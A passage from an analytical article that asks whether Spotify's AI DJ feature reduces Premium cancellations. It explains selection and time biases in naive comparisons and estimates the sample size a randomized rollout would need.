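Christian Luiga, Spotify's chief financial officer, told investors that the company's bets, including DJ, had "clearly quantified targets" for engagement, revenue, efficiency and retention (how many people keep paying for Premium). Söderström argued more generally that AI can increase retention and raise a subscriber's lifetime value, the amount Spotify expects to earn from them before they leave.

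These statements explain what Spotify wants from DJ. But the recap doesn't include the targets or any information on whether DJ has met them, and having a target isn't evidence that DJ has had an effect.

The company-wide results don't show DJ's effect either. Luiga said that lifetime value in the United States had risen by more than 70 per cent since 2022, and Norström said that streaming hours per subscriber had risen by 10 per cent worldwide between 2021 and 2025. Spotify launched DJ during both periods, but it also raised prices and added audiobooks to Premium, either of which could have contributed to the growth in lifetime value.

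Comparing cancellations among DJ users and everyone else would be misleading, because heavy listeners are probably more likely both to discover DJ and to keep Premium. Comparing people who chose the quiet setting with those who didn't would be just as misleading.

Time causes a similar problem. Suppose every subscriber has a 5 per cent chance of trying DJ in any month, and DJ has no effect on whether they stay. Someone who keeps Premium for two years has a 71 per cent chance of having tried DJ by the end, compared with 10 per cent for someone who cancels after two months. DJ users would have stayed much longer on average than non-users, but only because staying gave them more time to try it.

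DJ may have little room to increase how often people listen. More than 100 million subscribers already use Spotify on more than 28 days a month. DJ could still give them a reason not to switch to a rival, but any gain in listening days would have to come mostly from less frequent users, who are less likely to come across DJ.

The launch gave Spotify a good opportunity to measure DJ's effect on cancellations. In March 2023 Spotify said that DJ hadn't yet reached all users. If it had chosen at random who got DJ first, it could have compared cancellations between people with access and those still waiting. As in the commentary test, it would have had to count everyone with access, even those who never pressed play.

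The effect could be hard to detect. Suppose that 2 per cent of subscribers normally cancel each month, that 30 per cent of those with access use DJ, and that using it lowers their cancellation rate to 1.8 per cent. The rate for everyone with access then falls by only 0.06 percentage points. Spotify would need about 870,000 subscribers in each group to detect this reliably, by the formula used earlier for skipping. It has enough subscribers for such a test and a good reason to run one, because a fall of 0.06 percentage points across 306 million subscribers would mean about 184,000 fewer cancellations a month.
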